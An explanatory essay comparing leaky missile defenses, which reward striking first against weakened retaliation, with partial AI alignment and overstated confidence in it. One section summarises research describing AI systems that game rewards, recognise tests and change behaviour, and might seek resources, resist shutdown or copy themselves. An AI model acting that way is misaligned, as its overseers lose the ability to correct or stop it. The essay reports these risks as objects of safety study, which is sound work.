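# Leaky missile shields, weakened retaliation and partial confidence in AI alignment

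## Background on nuclear retaliation, missile defense and AI alignment

In the 1980s, critics of missile defense argued that a shield too weak to stop a full nuclear attack could still encourage its owner to strike first, because it could stop the enemy's weakened retaliation. A similar question now arises about artificial intelligence (AI). Does a partly effective method for keeping AI systems to their developers' intentions, or too much trust in one, encourage moving first instead of waiting for a full solution?

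### Deterrence by retaliation

For most of the Cold War, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could stop the other's missiles, so each threatened to retaliate if attacked. Deterrence by retaliation means trying to prevent an attack by convincing the potential attacker that it would lose more from the retaliation than it could gain from the attack.

A promise to retaliate can deter an attack only if the country can strike second, using weapons that survive the attack. A first strike aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used, and a successful one would leave the victim unable to retaliate. Many commentators in the 1950s overlooked this. Richard Rovere, for example, wrote that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied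 in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that the ten bombs would probably never arrive. He calculated that even at ten separate bases with very strong shelters, a bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving so large an attack.

Wohlstetter argued that this ability depends on clearing six hurdles. A retaliatory force has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the enemy's active defenses, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. A country that has just been hit by a first strike may clear these hurdles with only part of its force, and with damaged communications. The smaller, badly coordinated counterattack it can then mount is called ragged retaliation.

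Both superpowers spent heavily to ensure they could still retaliate effectively after being attacked. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara set the standard as "assured destruction", the ability to reliably inflict unacceptable damage on any attacker even after a surprise first strike. The United States then had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers underground, 656 launchers on 41 Polaris submarines, and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. By McNamara's figures, 400 of these would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The surplus reflected his rule that planners should assume the worst plausible case.

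The ability to retaliate was thought to help keep the peace because of how it affects leaders in a crisis, when both sides suspect that war is coming. If each side knows that its forces can survive an attack and still retaliate, neither has to rush to strike. Sankaran (2025), in *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense*, describes the hoped-for result as a situation in which neither power feels it must start a war merely because it fears annihilation if it waits. This is usually called crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by attacking first, even when it thinks war is likely. If one side's weapons are vulnerable, that side may fire early for fear of losing them, and its opponent, knowing this, may try to fire even earlier.

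A country is therefore safer when its enemy's retaliatory force is secure, and anything that protects its own cities from that force may make war more likely. The economist Thomas Schelling did much to develop this reasoning. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, it arguably provided the intellectual framework for the 1972 arms control agreements.

### The ABM Treaty

Missile defense affects the fifth of Wohlstetter's hurdles. The US Army began asking for a nationwide system in the late 1950s, and successive administrations put it off. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), by the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's technical advisory agency, gives the fullest account of these decisions. McNamara's analysts found that the United States would have to spend considerably more to offset Soviet missiles than the Soviet Union would spend to deploy them. In late 1966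 the Joint Chiefs of Staff nonetheless recommended an area defense of the whole country, with extra protection for 25 cities and later for 52.

McNamara's main objection to a heavy anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system was that, if the United States deployed one, Soviet leaders would "so increase their offensive capability as to cancel out our defensive advantage", as he argued in the 1967 speech (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He had made the case against missile defenses to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit that June. Kosygin was "bemused", according to the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021). Under pressure from Congress, McNamara ended the September speech by announcing a light system against China.

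American behavior in the 1960s supports part of his argument. Sankaran recounts that US planners prepared for a Soviet missile defense better than their intelligence agencies' highest estimates. To be sure of getting through, they bought missiles that each carried several independently aimed warheads. The resulting arsenal could kill half the Soviet population, although the Defense Department had judged that the ability to kill a fifth was enough for deterrence.

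President Nixon accepted the reasoning too. In 1969 he shifted the American system from defending cities to defending missile silos. He explained that a heavy defense of cities could not prevent catastrophic losses and might look like "the prelude to an offensive strategy threatening the Soviet deterrent". By the time formal talks began that November, Soviet leaders had apparently come to accept limits on defenses as well.

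Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) in Moscow on May 26, 1972. Under this agreement, usually called the ABM Treaty, neither country could defend its whole territory. Each could protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. The parties also agreed not to develop, test or deploy systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. In the preamble, they reasoned that limiting defenses would help curb the race in offensive arms and lower the risk of nuclear war. According to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the practical effect was that each side left the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through.

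It is hard to establish how well the first reason held up. The Office of Technology Assessment could not identify any offensive program that the agreements of the 1970s had clearly stopped, and the United States more than doubled its deliverable strategic warheads in the early and mid-1970s. American work on multiple warheads continued, although its official purpose had been to overcome Soviet defenses that the treaty now banned. Supporters could answer that the competition might have been worse without the treaty, but nobody can test that claim. Some critics rejected the premise, arguing that Soviet leaders had never accepted being vulnerable to retaliation and were using the treaty to hold back superior American technology.

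### From a perfect shield to a partial one

In his *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (March 23, 1983), President Ronald Reagan asked Americans to imagine that their security no longer rested on the threat of retaliation, because the United States could destroy Soviet missiles before they landed. He called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Opponents nicknamed the research program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Star Wars. Reagan conceded in the speech that defenses alongside offensive weapons "can be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy".

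Reagan's stated aim was to protect people. *A Shield in Space* (1989), a history by Lakoff and York, two open critics of the program, notes that he repeatedly insisted he did not want to gain superiority by adding a partial defense to a strong offense. His officials soon described a more modest goal. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that by 1985 SDI did not appear to be aiming for a defense that could protect the population against a determined Soviet effort to overcome it. The Defense Department spoke of research that might "support a better basis for deterring aggression". Administration officials envisaged a long transition in which both countries would deploy defenses and negotiate cuts in offensive weapons, while deterrence still depended largely on the threat of retaliation.

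The agency thought that fairly well-understood technology might make Soviet planners less sure of destroying American missile silos. Substantial protection for cities would take far greater advances, and ensuring that nearly all cities survived against an unrestricted Soviet force did not look feasible. For years at least, the program could therefore deliver only a leaky shield, a missile defense that stops some incoming warheads and lets others through. Critics worried that a leaky shield might cope with retaliation weakened by a first strike, even if it could never cope with a full attack.

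By the end of the twentieth century, the United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI without getting an operable system, according to the Center for History and New Media. In December 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, which allowed either party to leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. The withdrawal took effect in 2002, ending the treaty. The American government cited the risk of nuclear blackmail by a rogue state, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), which favors such agreements, credits the treaty with helping to make cuts in both arsenals possible while it lasted.

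### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. This is harder than giving clear instructions, because developers train a modern system rather than write its goals into it line by line. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, they reward the system for behavior they want, which makes that behavior more frequent.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how training AI systems with rewards can go wrong. The reward is a stand-in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it, sometimes by knowingly breaking rules. A reward also depends on what a system does and carries little information about why, so many different goals can produce the same good behavior in training and then lead to very different behavior in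 new conditions. Tests catch some of these problems, but the most advanced systems can frequently recognize a test and sometimes change their behavior when they do.

These researchers worry most about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. They focus on two kinds of system that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, and superintelligence would far exceed them. Even without malice or consciousness, a misaligned system would have reason to seek resources and resist being switched off, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption. It might copy itself to other computers or persuade its operators not to intervene.

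Researchers still disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey measured opinion, and the field has changed quickly since. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence the same year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

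### Racing and pacing

Developers may race even if the danger is serious. Racing means developing AI at full speed, while pacing means limiting its capability to what safety work can support. Companies race for markets. Governments may race because they suspect that whoever builds superintelligence first could gain a decisive and lasting advantage, or because they fear that a rival believes this. Safety work takes time and staff, and Rendall and colleagues assume that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. If so, even developers who would prefer to be careful may cut corners on safety, because less careful developers could build AGI first.

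How long a developer or country can pause for safety work without losing first place depends on its lead, the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival. Hypothetically, a company twelve months ahead could stop for six months of safety work and still finish first, while a company one month ahead could not. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to build a lead it could use for alignment when it mattered. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes a leader who wants to use the time that way, and they see little sign of that in Washington. They also doubt that China is currently racing to superintelligence, though they think American talk of a race could push it into one.

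### Why alignment comes in degrees

An alignment method can succeed only in part, although people often speak of "solving" alignment as if it were all or nothing. Training might stop a system from lying to its users, for example, but leave it just as likely to cheat on a programming task. A method might work on one company's model but fail on another that learned from different data. It might also work only up to some level of capability, perhaps for as long as human reviewers can still judge whether the system's work is sound. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an aligned system may not remain aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems.

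Partial alignment here means methods that lower the risk of loss of control without removing it. Overstated confidence means believing that the risk is lower than it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new training method reduces a system's risk of loss of control from 20 percent to 5 percent. The method provides partial alignment, but a developer who concludes that the risk is now 1 percent has overstated confidence. Overstated confidence can also arise when the method doesn't work at all.

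Rendall and colleagues think apparent success in aligning AGI could make governments and companies complacent. They see a precedent in nuclear weapons. Because no nuclear war has happened so far, states behave as if deterrence will work forever, although it is almost certain to fail over a long enough period. This claim is based on the hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard rate is constant at *h* per year, the chance of getting through *T* years without disaster is (1 − *h*)^*T*. At an illustrative 1 percent a year, that chance is about 90 percent over ten years, 37 percent over a century and 5 percent over three centuries.

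There is no reason to expect the rate of risk from AI to be constant. It could rise as systems become more capable and fall as safety work catches up, so the total risk depends on how high the rate goes and how long it stays there.

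## Why an imperfect missile defense works best after a first strike

A leaky shield can stop retaliation more easily than a full attack, because a country that has already been hit has fewer warheads to launch and launches them with less coordination. In Partisan Review's panel discussion *Star Wars* (1986), John Pike, a space policy analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, said leaky defenses would be much more effective against small retaliatory attacks than against massive first strikes, so each side would have a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis.

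William Phillips, the editor of Partisan Review, did not see why an imperfect missile defense would work best after a first strike. Pike told the magazine's panel that the side striking first could destroy much of the other's retaliatory force, damage its defenses, and then intercept most of what was left. He estimated that if both sides had leaky shields, the country that struck first could kill roughly 200 million people and the other might kill roughly 20 million. He saw no incentive to strike first without shields, because neither country could prevent retaliation.

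Later in the Partisan Review discussion, Pike said a second strike would kill "ten to twenty million tops". He also quoted what he called a buzzphrase: "A leaking umbrella is more effective against a drizzle than a downpour." By a drizzle he meant a "ragged and greatly reduced second strike". Phillips objected that a leaky umbrella doesn't create a downpour. He had a point, since a shield gives nobody a reason to want a war. Whether a first-strike advantage makes war more likely is a separate question.

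The worry was already old, and opponents of missile defense were not the only people who had it. Pike attributed it to Reagan's 1983 speech, and Nixon had voiced a similar concern in 1969. In 1984 the political scientist Charles Glaser published *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad*, a title that extends the criticism to shields that work well. After the Cold War, he and the arms control scholar Steve Fetter wrote in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2001) that a limited American shield would be a "normal" security issue if it concerned only missiles from rogue states.

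### How a first strike weakens the retaliation

By then, Fetter (1994) had already put numbers on each step of the argument in *Strategic Defenses*. He modeled a war between the United States, with about 3,500 warheads, and Russia, with about 3,000. Each country had a shield with 500 interceptors on the ground and others in orbit. The shield was meant to stop small attacks, such as an unauthorized launch by one submarine commander, and would stop 99 warheads in an attack of 100.

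A first strike would destroy most of the weapons that could be used to retaliate. If Russia sent one warhead at each of the 500 American missiles in silos, each warhead would have about a 74 percent chance of destroying its silo, according to Fetter's formulas. An American missile could retaliate only if it was on alert (95 percent), worked properly (90 percent) and escaped destruction (26 percent). Multiplying these gives 22 percent, so about 110 of the 500 missiles would remain usable. The attack would also destroy submarines in port and bombers that were not ready to take off. In total, about 1,100 American warheads would survive a strike in peacetime, about 1,000 of them on submarines at sea.

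The surviving forces then need orders, and the attacker can interfere with those too. Fetter pointed out that interceptors in orbit could also destroy satellites, which might leave Russia unable to communicate with its retaliatory forces. Even if the orders got through, the victim of a surprise attack could hardly fire all its remaining weapons at once.

The orbiting interceptors are designed to hit missiles soon after launch, and only a few are close enough at any moment, so most missiles get away if a country fires them all at once. Fetter estimated that this layer would stop only about 50 of Russia's 500 land-based missiles in a first strike. More interceptors come into range as they circle the Earth if the launches are spread out over time. If the submarines in one patrol zone took two to three times as long to fire their missiles as a single submarine would, the interceptors could destroy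 four to five times as many missiles.

The victim could try to fire a few missiles to use up the nearest interceptors, then send the rest through the gap. Fetter thought this implausible. It would require tracking equipment that still worked after the first strike, and perhaps days of waiting for the gap to pass overhead.

In Fetter's model, about 600 of the 1,100 surviving American warheads get past the orbiting interceptors, and 130 of those get past the interceptors on the ground. The number of Russian warheads falls from 830 to 260 and then to fewer than 30. Those could still kill 5 to 10 million people if Russia aimed them at the most crowded American cities. Without the shield, either country's retaliation could kill 60 to 100 million. Fetter's result is fairly close to Pike's rough estimate of 10 to 20 million, given in a debate, although Fetter assumes smaller arsenals and a surprise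 attack in peacetime.

### Shields that stop a number and shields that stop a share

One way a shield can leak is by running out of interceptors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shield can stop 900 warheads before it runs out. In a full attack of 5,000 warheads, 4,100 get through, which is hardly better than having no shield. If a first strike leaves the enemy with 1,000 warheads to retaliate with, only 100 get through. The shield stops 18 percent of the full attack and 90 percent of the retaliation, which fits the umbrella comparison.

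Another shield might stop a fixed share of warheads, however many there were. For instance, it could have plenty of interceptors but a sensor that misses one warhead in five. This kind of shield favors the first striker only because damage levels off once enough warheads have landed and there is little left to destroy. Stopping half of an overwhelming attack may therefore save almost nobody, while stopping half of a small one could save most of a country.

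If damage kept rising with every warhead, a shield that stops a fixed share of them would make going first less rewarding. Suppose a first strike cuts the enemy's force from 5,000 warheads to 1,000. Going first then spares the attacker 4,000 warheads without a shield, but only 2,000 with a shield that stops half.

However, the damage from nuclear weapons levels off as an attack grows. The casualty studies Fetter used imply that adding a third more destructive power to an already devastating attack would raise deaths by only 5 to 12 percent. McNamara's standard of assured destruction also relied on this leveling off.

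Real shields will probably fall between these two types. Fetter's example is a shield with two layers of 300 interceptors each. Against 100 warheads, each layer can fire three interceptors at every warhead, and the shield destroys 99. Against 600, it has only enough interceptors for one shot at each warhead, and it destroys about 320. The number destroyed more than triples, but the share falls from 99 percent to 53 percent. Adding more warheads would barely change the number destroyed, because every interceptor is already in use.

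### Why the reward is greatest in the middle

The fixed-share shield is the less obvious case. In this invented example, each country has 5,000 warheads, and a first strike leaves its victim with 1,000. It takes 1,000 warheads landing on a country to destroy it completely, which counts as 100 points of damage. Fewer warheads do proportionally less damage, so 500 cause 50 points.

| Share of warheads the shield stops | Damage if the enemy strikes first | Damage if the country strikes first | Damage avoided by going first |
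|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 80% | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 90% | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no shield, the 1,000 retaliating warheads are enough for total destruction, so going first gains nothing. When the shield stops half, 2,500 warheads from a full attack still land and destroy everything, but only 500 land in retaliation. When it stops 80 percent, 1,000 warheads from a full attack land, still just enough for total destruction, compared with 200 in retaliation. Any better shield starts to protect the country even when the enemy strikes first, so the country gains less by going first, and with a perfect shield it gains nothing.

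More generally, let *N* be the number of warheads in a full attack, *R* the number that survive a first strike, and *K* the number that must land to cause total destruction. The reward for going first is greatest when the shield stops a share 1 − *K*/*N* of incoming warheads, because a full attack is then just large enough to destroy everything. At that point, going first avoids a share 1 − *R*/*N* of total destruction. In the example, both shares happen to be 80 percent.

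With a different value of *K*, a poor shield may create no incentive to strike first. If 400 warheads were enough for total destruction, a shield that stopped half would let 500 through in retaliation, and the country that struck first would still be destroyed. Striking first would bring an advantage only if the shield stopped more than 60 percent of warheads, and the advantage would be greatest at 92 percent.

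The example also exaggerates the reward by assuming that an enemy striking first would aim all 5,000 warheads at the country's cities and industry, when it would aim many of them at missile silos. If it aimed only 2,000 at cities and industry, the largest reward would fall to 50 points, for a shield that stopped half the warheads.

If a shield stops a fixed number of warheads, the reward rises to 100 points when the shield can stop all 1,000 retaliating warheads. It stays at 100 until the shield can stop 4,000, then falls, reaching zero at 5,000.

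All these figures compare two ways of fighting a war. Even with the 80 percent shield, a country that strikes first suffers 20 points of damage that it would have avoided by staying at peace.

### What else the argument needs

The first striker's shield still has to work when the retaliation arrives. If the victim can disable it with a few surviving anti-satellite weapons, the shield no longer rewards striking first. But if only a well-planned surprise attack could disable it, the incentive to strike first grows, because the owner has to go first to keep the shield. In the worked example, a country with such a shield suffers 100 points of damage whenever the enemy strikes first. A 90 percent shield then makes going first worth 90 points instead of 40, and even a perfect shield leaves an incentive to strike.

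Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that has long worked for the US military, raised this problem during the SDI debate. In *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival*, Kent and DeValk (1986) thought the United States could, in the right conditions, reach full protection against ballistic missiles without passing through a period in which either side had a great incentive to strike first. They judged a stable transition less likely if the defenses were vulnerable to attack, or if both sides kept deploying silo-destroying weapons without making their own forces harder to destroy.

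An attacker also has to trust the shield, which nobody can test against a real nuclear retaliation beforehand. Suppose leaders believe that their shield stops 80 percent of warheads when it stops only 20 percent. If they strike first, they expect 20 points of damage from the retaliation but suffer 80. They also expect going first to spare them 80 points of damage, when it spares them only 20.

Fetter noted that military planners, when they assess the worst case, usually underestimate their own weapons and overestimate the enemy's. This caution might make an attacker hesitate, but it could also convince the other side that its own retaliation would fail.

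Some supporters of SDI shared this concern about vulnerable weapons but reached the opposite conclusion. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* blamed crisis instability on the absence of defenses, arguing that unprotected land-based missiles invite attack. This is a good argument for defending missile silos. In the worked example, the largest reward for attacking first would fall from 80 points to 40 if the victim's defenses saved enough missiles to leave it with 3,000 warheads. The argument is weaker for a thin nationwide shield, because Fetter expected a massive first strike to overwhelm the limited shield in his model, so that few additional silos would survive.

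### Submarines and forces on alert

The argument fails if most of the enemy's retaliatory weapons are safe at sea. Suppose that 4,000 of the 5,000 warheads in the example are on submarines that the attacker cannot find. A shield that stops half would let 2,000 through, enough for total destruction, so going first would gain nothing. Even with an 80 percent shield, going first would reduce the damage only from 100 points to 80. If a first strike could not destroy any weapons, it would give the attacker no advantage, however good the shield.

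Having some submarines at sea is not enough, because the surviving warheads must far outnumber those the shield can handle. In Fetter's peacetime case, about 1,000 American warheads were safely at sea, and the Russian shield still stopped most of them.

The Soviet Union was more exposed to a first strike than the United States. Fetter assumed that two-thirds of American missile submarines would be at sea in peacetime, while the Soviet navy had kept only about 12 of its 60 at sea during the Cold War. Pike told the Partisan Review panel that Soviet submarines were "as noisy as old washing machines". Govind Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, writes that in the 1980s the United States could detect and track almost all Soviet ballistic missile submarines.

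A leaky American shield would therefore have threatened Soviet retaliation much more than a leaky Soviet shield would have threatened American retaliation. Pike said both sides would feel a similar incentive, but his argument is more convincing for the American side. He partly acknowledged this, since he thought the best case for SDI was that by the mid-to-late 1990s it might help the United States strike first without the Soviet Union being able to do much about it.

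The argument is also weaker in a crisis, the situation it is meant for, because countries then send more submarines to sea and prepare their bombers to take off. Fetter found that with Russian forces on crisis alert, 1,600 of their warheads would survive a first strike and 540 would get past the American defenses. Those 540 could kill 50 to 100 million people. More than half of their destructive power would come from bombers, which missile interceptors are not built to stop.

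The incentive in his model is therefore strongest for a surprise attack in peacetime, which most analysts considered implausible. Fetter did not dismiss the possibility, because leaders sometimes keep their forces at low readiness even in a crisis. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did so during the Cuban missile crisis, presumably because he thought raising the alert would make war more likely.

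In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, another RAND study, Kent and Thaler (1990) also called effective bomber forces critical to any move toward relying on defense. They worried less than Fetter about small shields. They thought American and Soviet defenses could handle accidental launches and attacks by other countries without creating a first-strike problem, although the first phase of the planned American system seemed too large. The size of the arsenals may explain part of the disagreement. Fetter was writing after the two countries had agreed to deep cuts, and he argued that a limited shield becomes more dangerous as arsenals shrink. If each side had only 500 warheads, such a shield might stop the entire retaliation.

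### Later versions of the argument

After the Cold War, Russia's submarines largely stopped going to sea. In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, the political scientists Lieber and Press (2006) reported that the submarines had made about two patrols a year since 2000, compared with 60 in 1990. Most of the time, all nine submarines were in port. Lieber and Press ran a computer model of a surprise American attack that sent at least one submarine-launched warhead or cruise missile at every Russian nuclear weapon system. The simulated attack had a good chance of destroying every bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile, even if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than they assumed, or only 70 percent reliable.

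Lieber and Press argued that the main value of missile defense would be "as an adjunct to a U.S. first-strike capability". They agreed with critics that Russia or China could easily overwhelm the American shield with warheads and decoys. But they argued that a country that had just suffered an American attack would have so few left that even a modest or inefficient shield might stop them. They added that a first strike would involve many uncertainties and that their model did not mean that one was likely.

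Their forecast for China has held up less well. In 2006 China had 18 intercontinental missiles, and they saw little chance that it would build a force able to survive a first strike within a decade. It has since expanded its arsenal rapidly. Bunn (2025), in *Golden Dome Dangers*, attributes much of this growth to China's desire for a dependable deterrent against a United States that could attack its nuclear forces and then use missile defenses to "mop up the remainder". A country that fears a first strike can therefore build more warheads so that more of them would survive one.

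Bunn, a Harvard professor who has spent decades talking with Russian and Chinese nuclear experts, was writing about Golden Dome, the missile defense program President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025. He makes almost the same argument as Pike: missile defenses would "inevitably be more effective against the reduced, disorganized retaliation" after a first strike than against a massive surprise attack, and this could make nuclear crises more dangerous.

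The American shield is still small. Bunn counted 44 interceptors, fewer than the 100 the ABM Treaty once allowed. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that its first stage would focus on rogue states and on surprise attacks against American leaders. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that he expects to finish this stage by 2028 and a more advanced one by 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that everything Trump's order called for would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

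Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, see no prospect of an effective defense against long-range missiles in the foreseeable future. They still consider Golden Dome dangerous because rivals will respond to what they think it might someday do. Russia could quickly add warheads to its existing missiles, and since February 2026 no treaty has limited how many it deploys. A shield may provoke a response even if its owner would never trust it enough to attack.

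The protection submarines give may not last either. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could make military engineering much cheaper by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI might then afford enough radar satellites and underwater drones to track an enemy's submarines, along with tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. He notes that the stronger a country's missile defense is, "the less thorough its first strike has to be". This is a forecast about systems nobody has built, and the drones would need much better autonomy than they have now.

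## Whether a first-strike advantage makes war more likely

A leaky shield can make striking first less harmful to a country than striking second without leading anyone to start a war. The physicist George Chapline raised this point with Pike in the Partisan Review discussion. He accepted that a shield might give one side an incentive to strike first, but he knew of "absolutely no argument" proving that nuclear war would then be significantly more likely. He considered it prejudicial to call this situation "destabilizing." He would have been "completely comfortable" with an American shield and no Soviet one, although he expected the Soviet Union to build its own in response.

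Pike replied with what he called the "clever briefer" problem. In his scenario, a country's leaders have been awake in a bunker for thirty-six hours during the worst crisis of the nuclear age, with no idea what the enemy intends. A confident colonel tells them that 150 million of their people will die if the enemy strikes first, but that if their own country strikes first, only about a hundred warheads will land in retaliation and 20 million will die. Pike feared that desperate leaders might accept this as a plan for winning. He conceded that nobody has data on how nuclear wars start, which makes it very hard to establish why one does or does not occur.

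Since either kind of war is far worse than peace, the colonel's plan should appeal only to leaders who already think an attack is likely.

### How fear of attack can feed on itself

Schelling (1958) explained in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* how sensible leaders might come to expect an attack. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks this, so each has a reason to fire first. Schelling asked whether such fears could multiply even between two rational players who both understood their predicament.

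Suppose a country is certain to suffer damage *F* if it strikes first, and would suffer damage *S* if the enemy does. If it waits, it suffers *S* only if the enemy attacks, so if it puts the chance of an attack at *p*, its expected damage is *p* × *S*. Striking first therefore leads to less expected damage only if *p* is greater than *F*/*S*.

In the earlier invented example, both kinds of war cause 100 points of damage when there is no shield, so no level of suspicion makes striking first worthwhile. A shield that stops half the warheads cuts *F* to 50, and striking first becomes worthwhile once the chance of attack exceeds 50 percent. With an 80 percent shield, *F* is 20 and the threshold drops to 20 percent. A 90 percent shield halves both *F* and *S*, so the threshold stays at 20 percent.

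Fear of being attacked can itself raise the risk of war. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each government sees a 10 percent chance that the other has already decided to attack. That is below the 20 percent threshold, so both should wait. But each government also knows that the other is making the same calculation with imperfect information. If it sees a 15 percent chance that an otherwise peaceful enemy will attack out of fear, the total risk rises to 23.5 percent (10 percent plus 15 percent of the remaining 90 percent). That is enough to justify attacking with the 80 percent shield, but not with the 50 percent shield. If the enemy guesses this, its own estimate of the risk rises too.

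Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that a country can benefit when its enemy's weapons are safe from attack.

The calculation shows how two countries that both want peace could end up at war. It doesn't show how often leaders would estimate the chance of attack at one in five or higher, or whether they would act on that estimate. Striking first makes a possible war certain, and leaders may hope that a crisis will pass even when the calculation favors attacking.

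### Measuring the incentive

In the 1980s Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force lieutenant general at RAND, tried to measure the incentive to strike first, work he later described in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008). Kent had long been uneasy about the usual test of deterrence, which compared the Soviet Union's losses in a war it started with its losses in peacetime. He thought leaders in a crisis would compare their losses if they struck first with their losses if they waited. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) developed a method based on this comparison.

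Kent distinguished first-strike stability from crisis stability. First-strike stability depends only on the two sides' weapons and how they are deployed. Crisis stability also depends on stress, bad information and misread intentions, and Kent did not believe anyone could quantify it.

The RAND analysts began with the number of weapons on each side and the share on alert. They assumed an attacker would attack the most rewarding military targets first, such as submarines in port and bombers on the ground, and then missiles in silos. They then used curves to estimate how much damage the remaining weapons could do to each country's population, industry and other assets. By their estimate, 2,000 weapons could destroy 80 percent of what the United States valued but only about 55 percent of what the Soviet Union valued, because American targets were more concentrated.

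Kent defined the cost of a war to each side as follows, with damage running from 0 for none to 1 for total destruction:

cost = own damage + 0.3 × (1 − enemy's damage)

The second term counts the damage a country fails to inflict. Kent gave it a weight of only 0.3 because he assumed that leaders care more about limiting their own losses. If both countries lose 70 percent, for example, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79. He then combined four costs into one index:

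index = (US cost of going first ÷ US cost of going second) × (Soviet cost of going first ÷ Soviet cost of going second)

An index of 1 means neither side gains by going first. An index near 0 means at least one side could avoid almost all its losses in a war by starting it. The table applies Kent's formula to the invented shields from the worked example, with two identical countries.

| Share of warheads each shield stops | Cost of going first | Cost of going second | Index |
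|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 1.24 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The index is lowest for the 80 percent shield, which also gave the greatest reward for striking first in the earlier calculation. The index partly recovers at 90 percent, but that depends on Kent's weight of 0.3. If leaders cared only about damage to their own side, the index would stay at 0.04 for every shield from 80 percent to just short of perfect.

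Kent and Thaler analyzed real forces and judged that first-strike stability was robust without defenses, but that nationwide defenses against the other side's missiles would generally erode it. In the RAND memoir, Kent places the worst region at middling levels of defense, where an American shield could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and a Soviet one about 2,000 to 5,000. He called this region a "sinkhole". The contour lines on his chart run from 0.8 down to 0.4, a much milder drop than in the invented example.

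Even when two shields are equally capable, one side can have more reason to strike first. Kent and DeValk gave an example in which each side's shield could stop 3,800 warheads. In a Soviet first strike, 1,200 of the Soviet Union's 5,000 silo-destroying warheads would get through. The United States would have 3,800 warheads left, most of them on submarines, and the Soviet shield could stop them all. If the United States struck first, the Soviet shield would stop all 1,500 of its silo-destroying warheads, and 3,200 Soviet warheads would get through in return. Kent called the Soviet position "conditional survival" because the country could survive only by striking first. The example omits bombers, which Kent thought the United States would have to rely on heavily during any buildup of defenses.

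Kent's index gives some support to Chapline's preference for a one-sided American shield. If only one country has a very strong shield, it suffers little and the other suffers terribly, whichever strikes first. Neither gains much from going first, so the index is high. But the index does not compare war with peace. A country with such a shield could attack with little fear of retaliation, and its rival would have good reason to worry about that even if the index were close to 1.

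Kent once explained the method to a senior SDI official, ending with the chart showing the sinkhole. The official pointed to a spot near the middle, where stability was lowest, and said, "This is where we want to be." Kent concluded that no analysis would sway the program's advocates unless it suited their plans.

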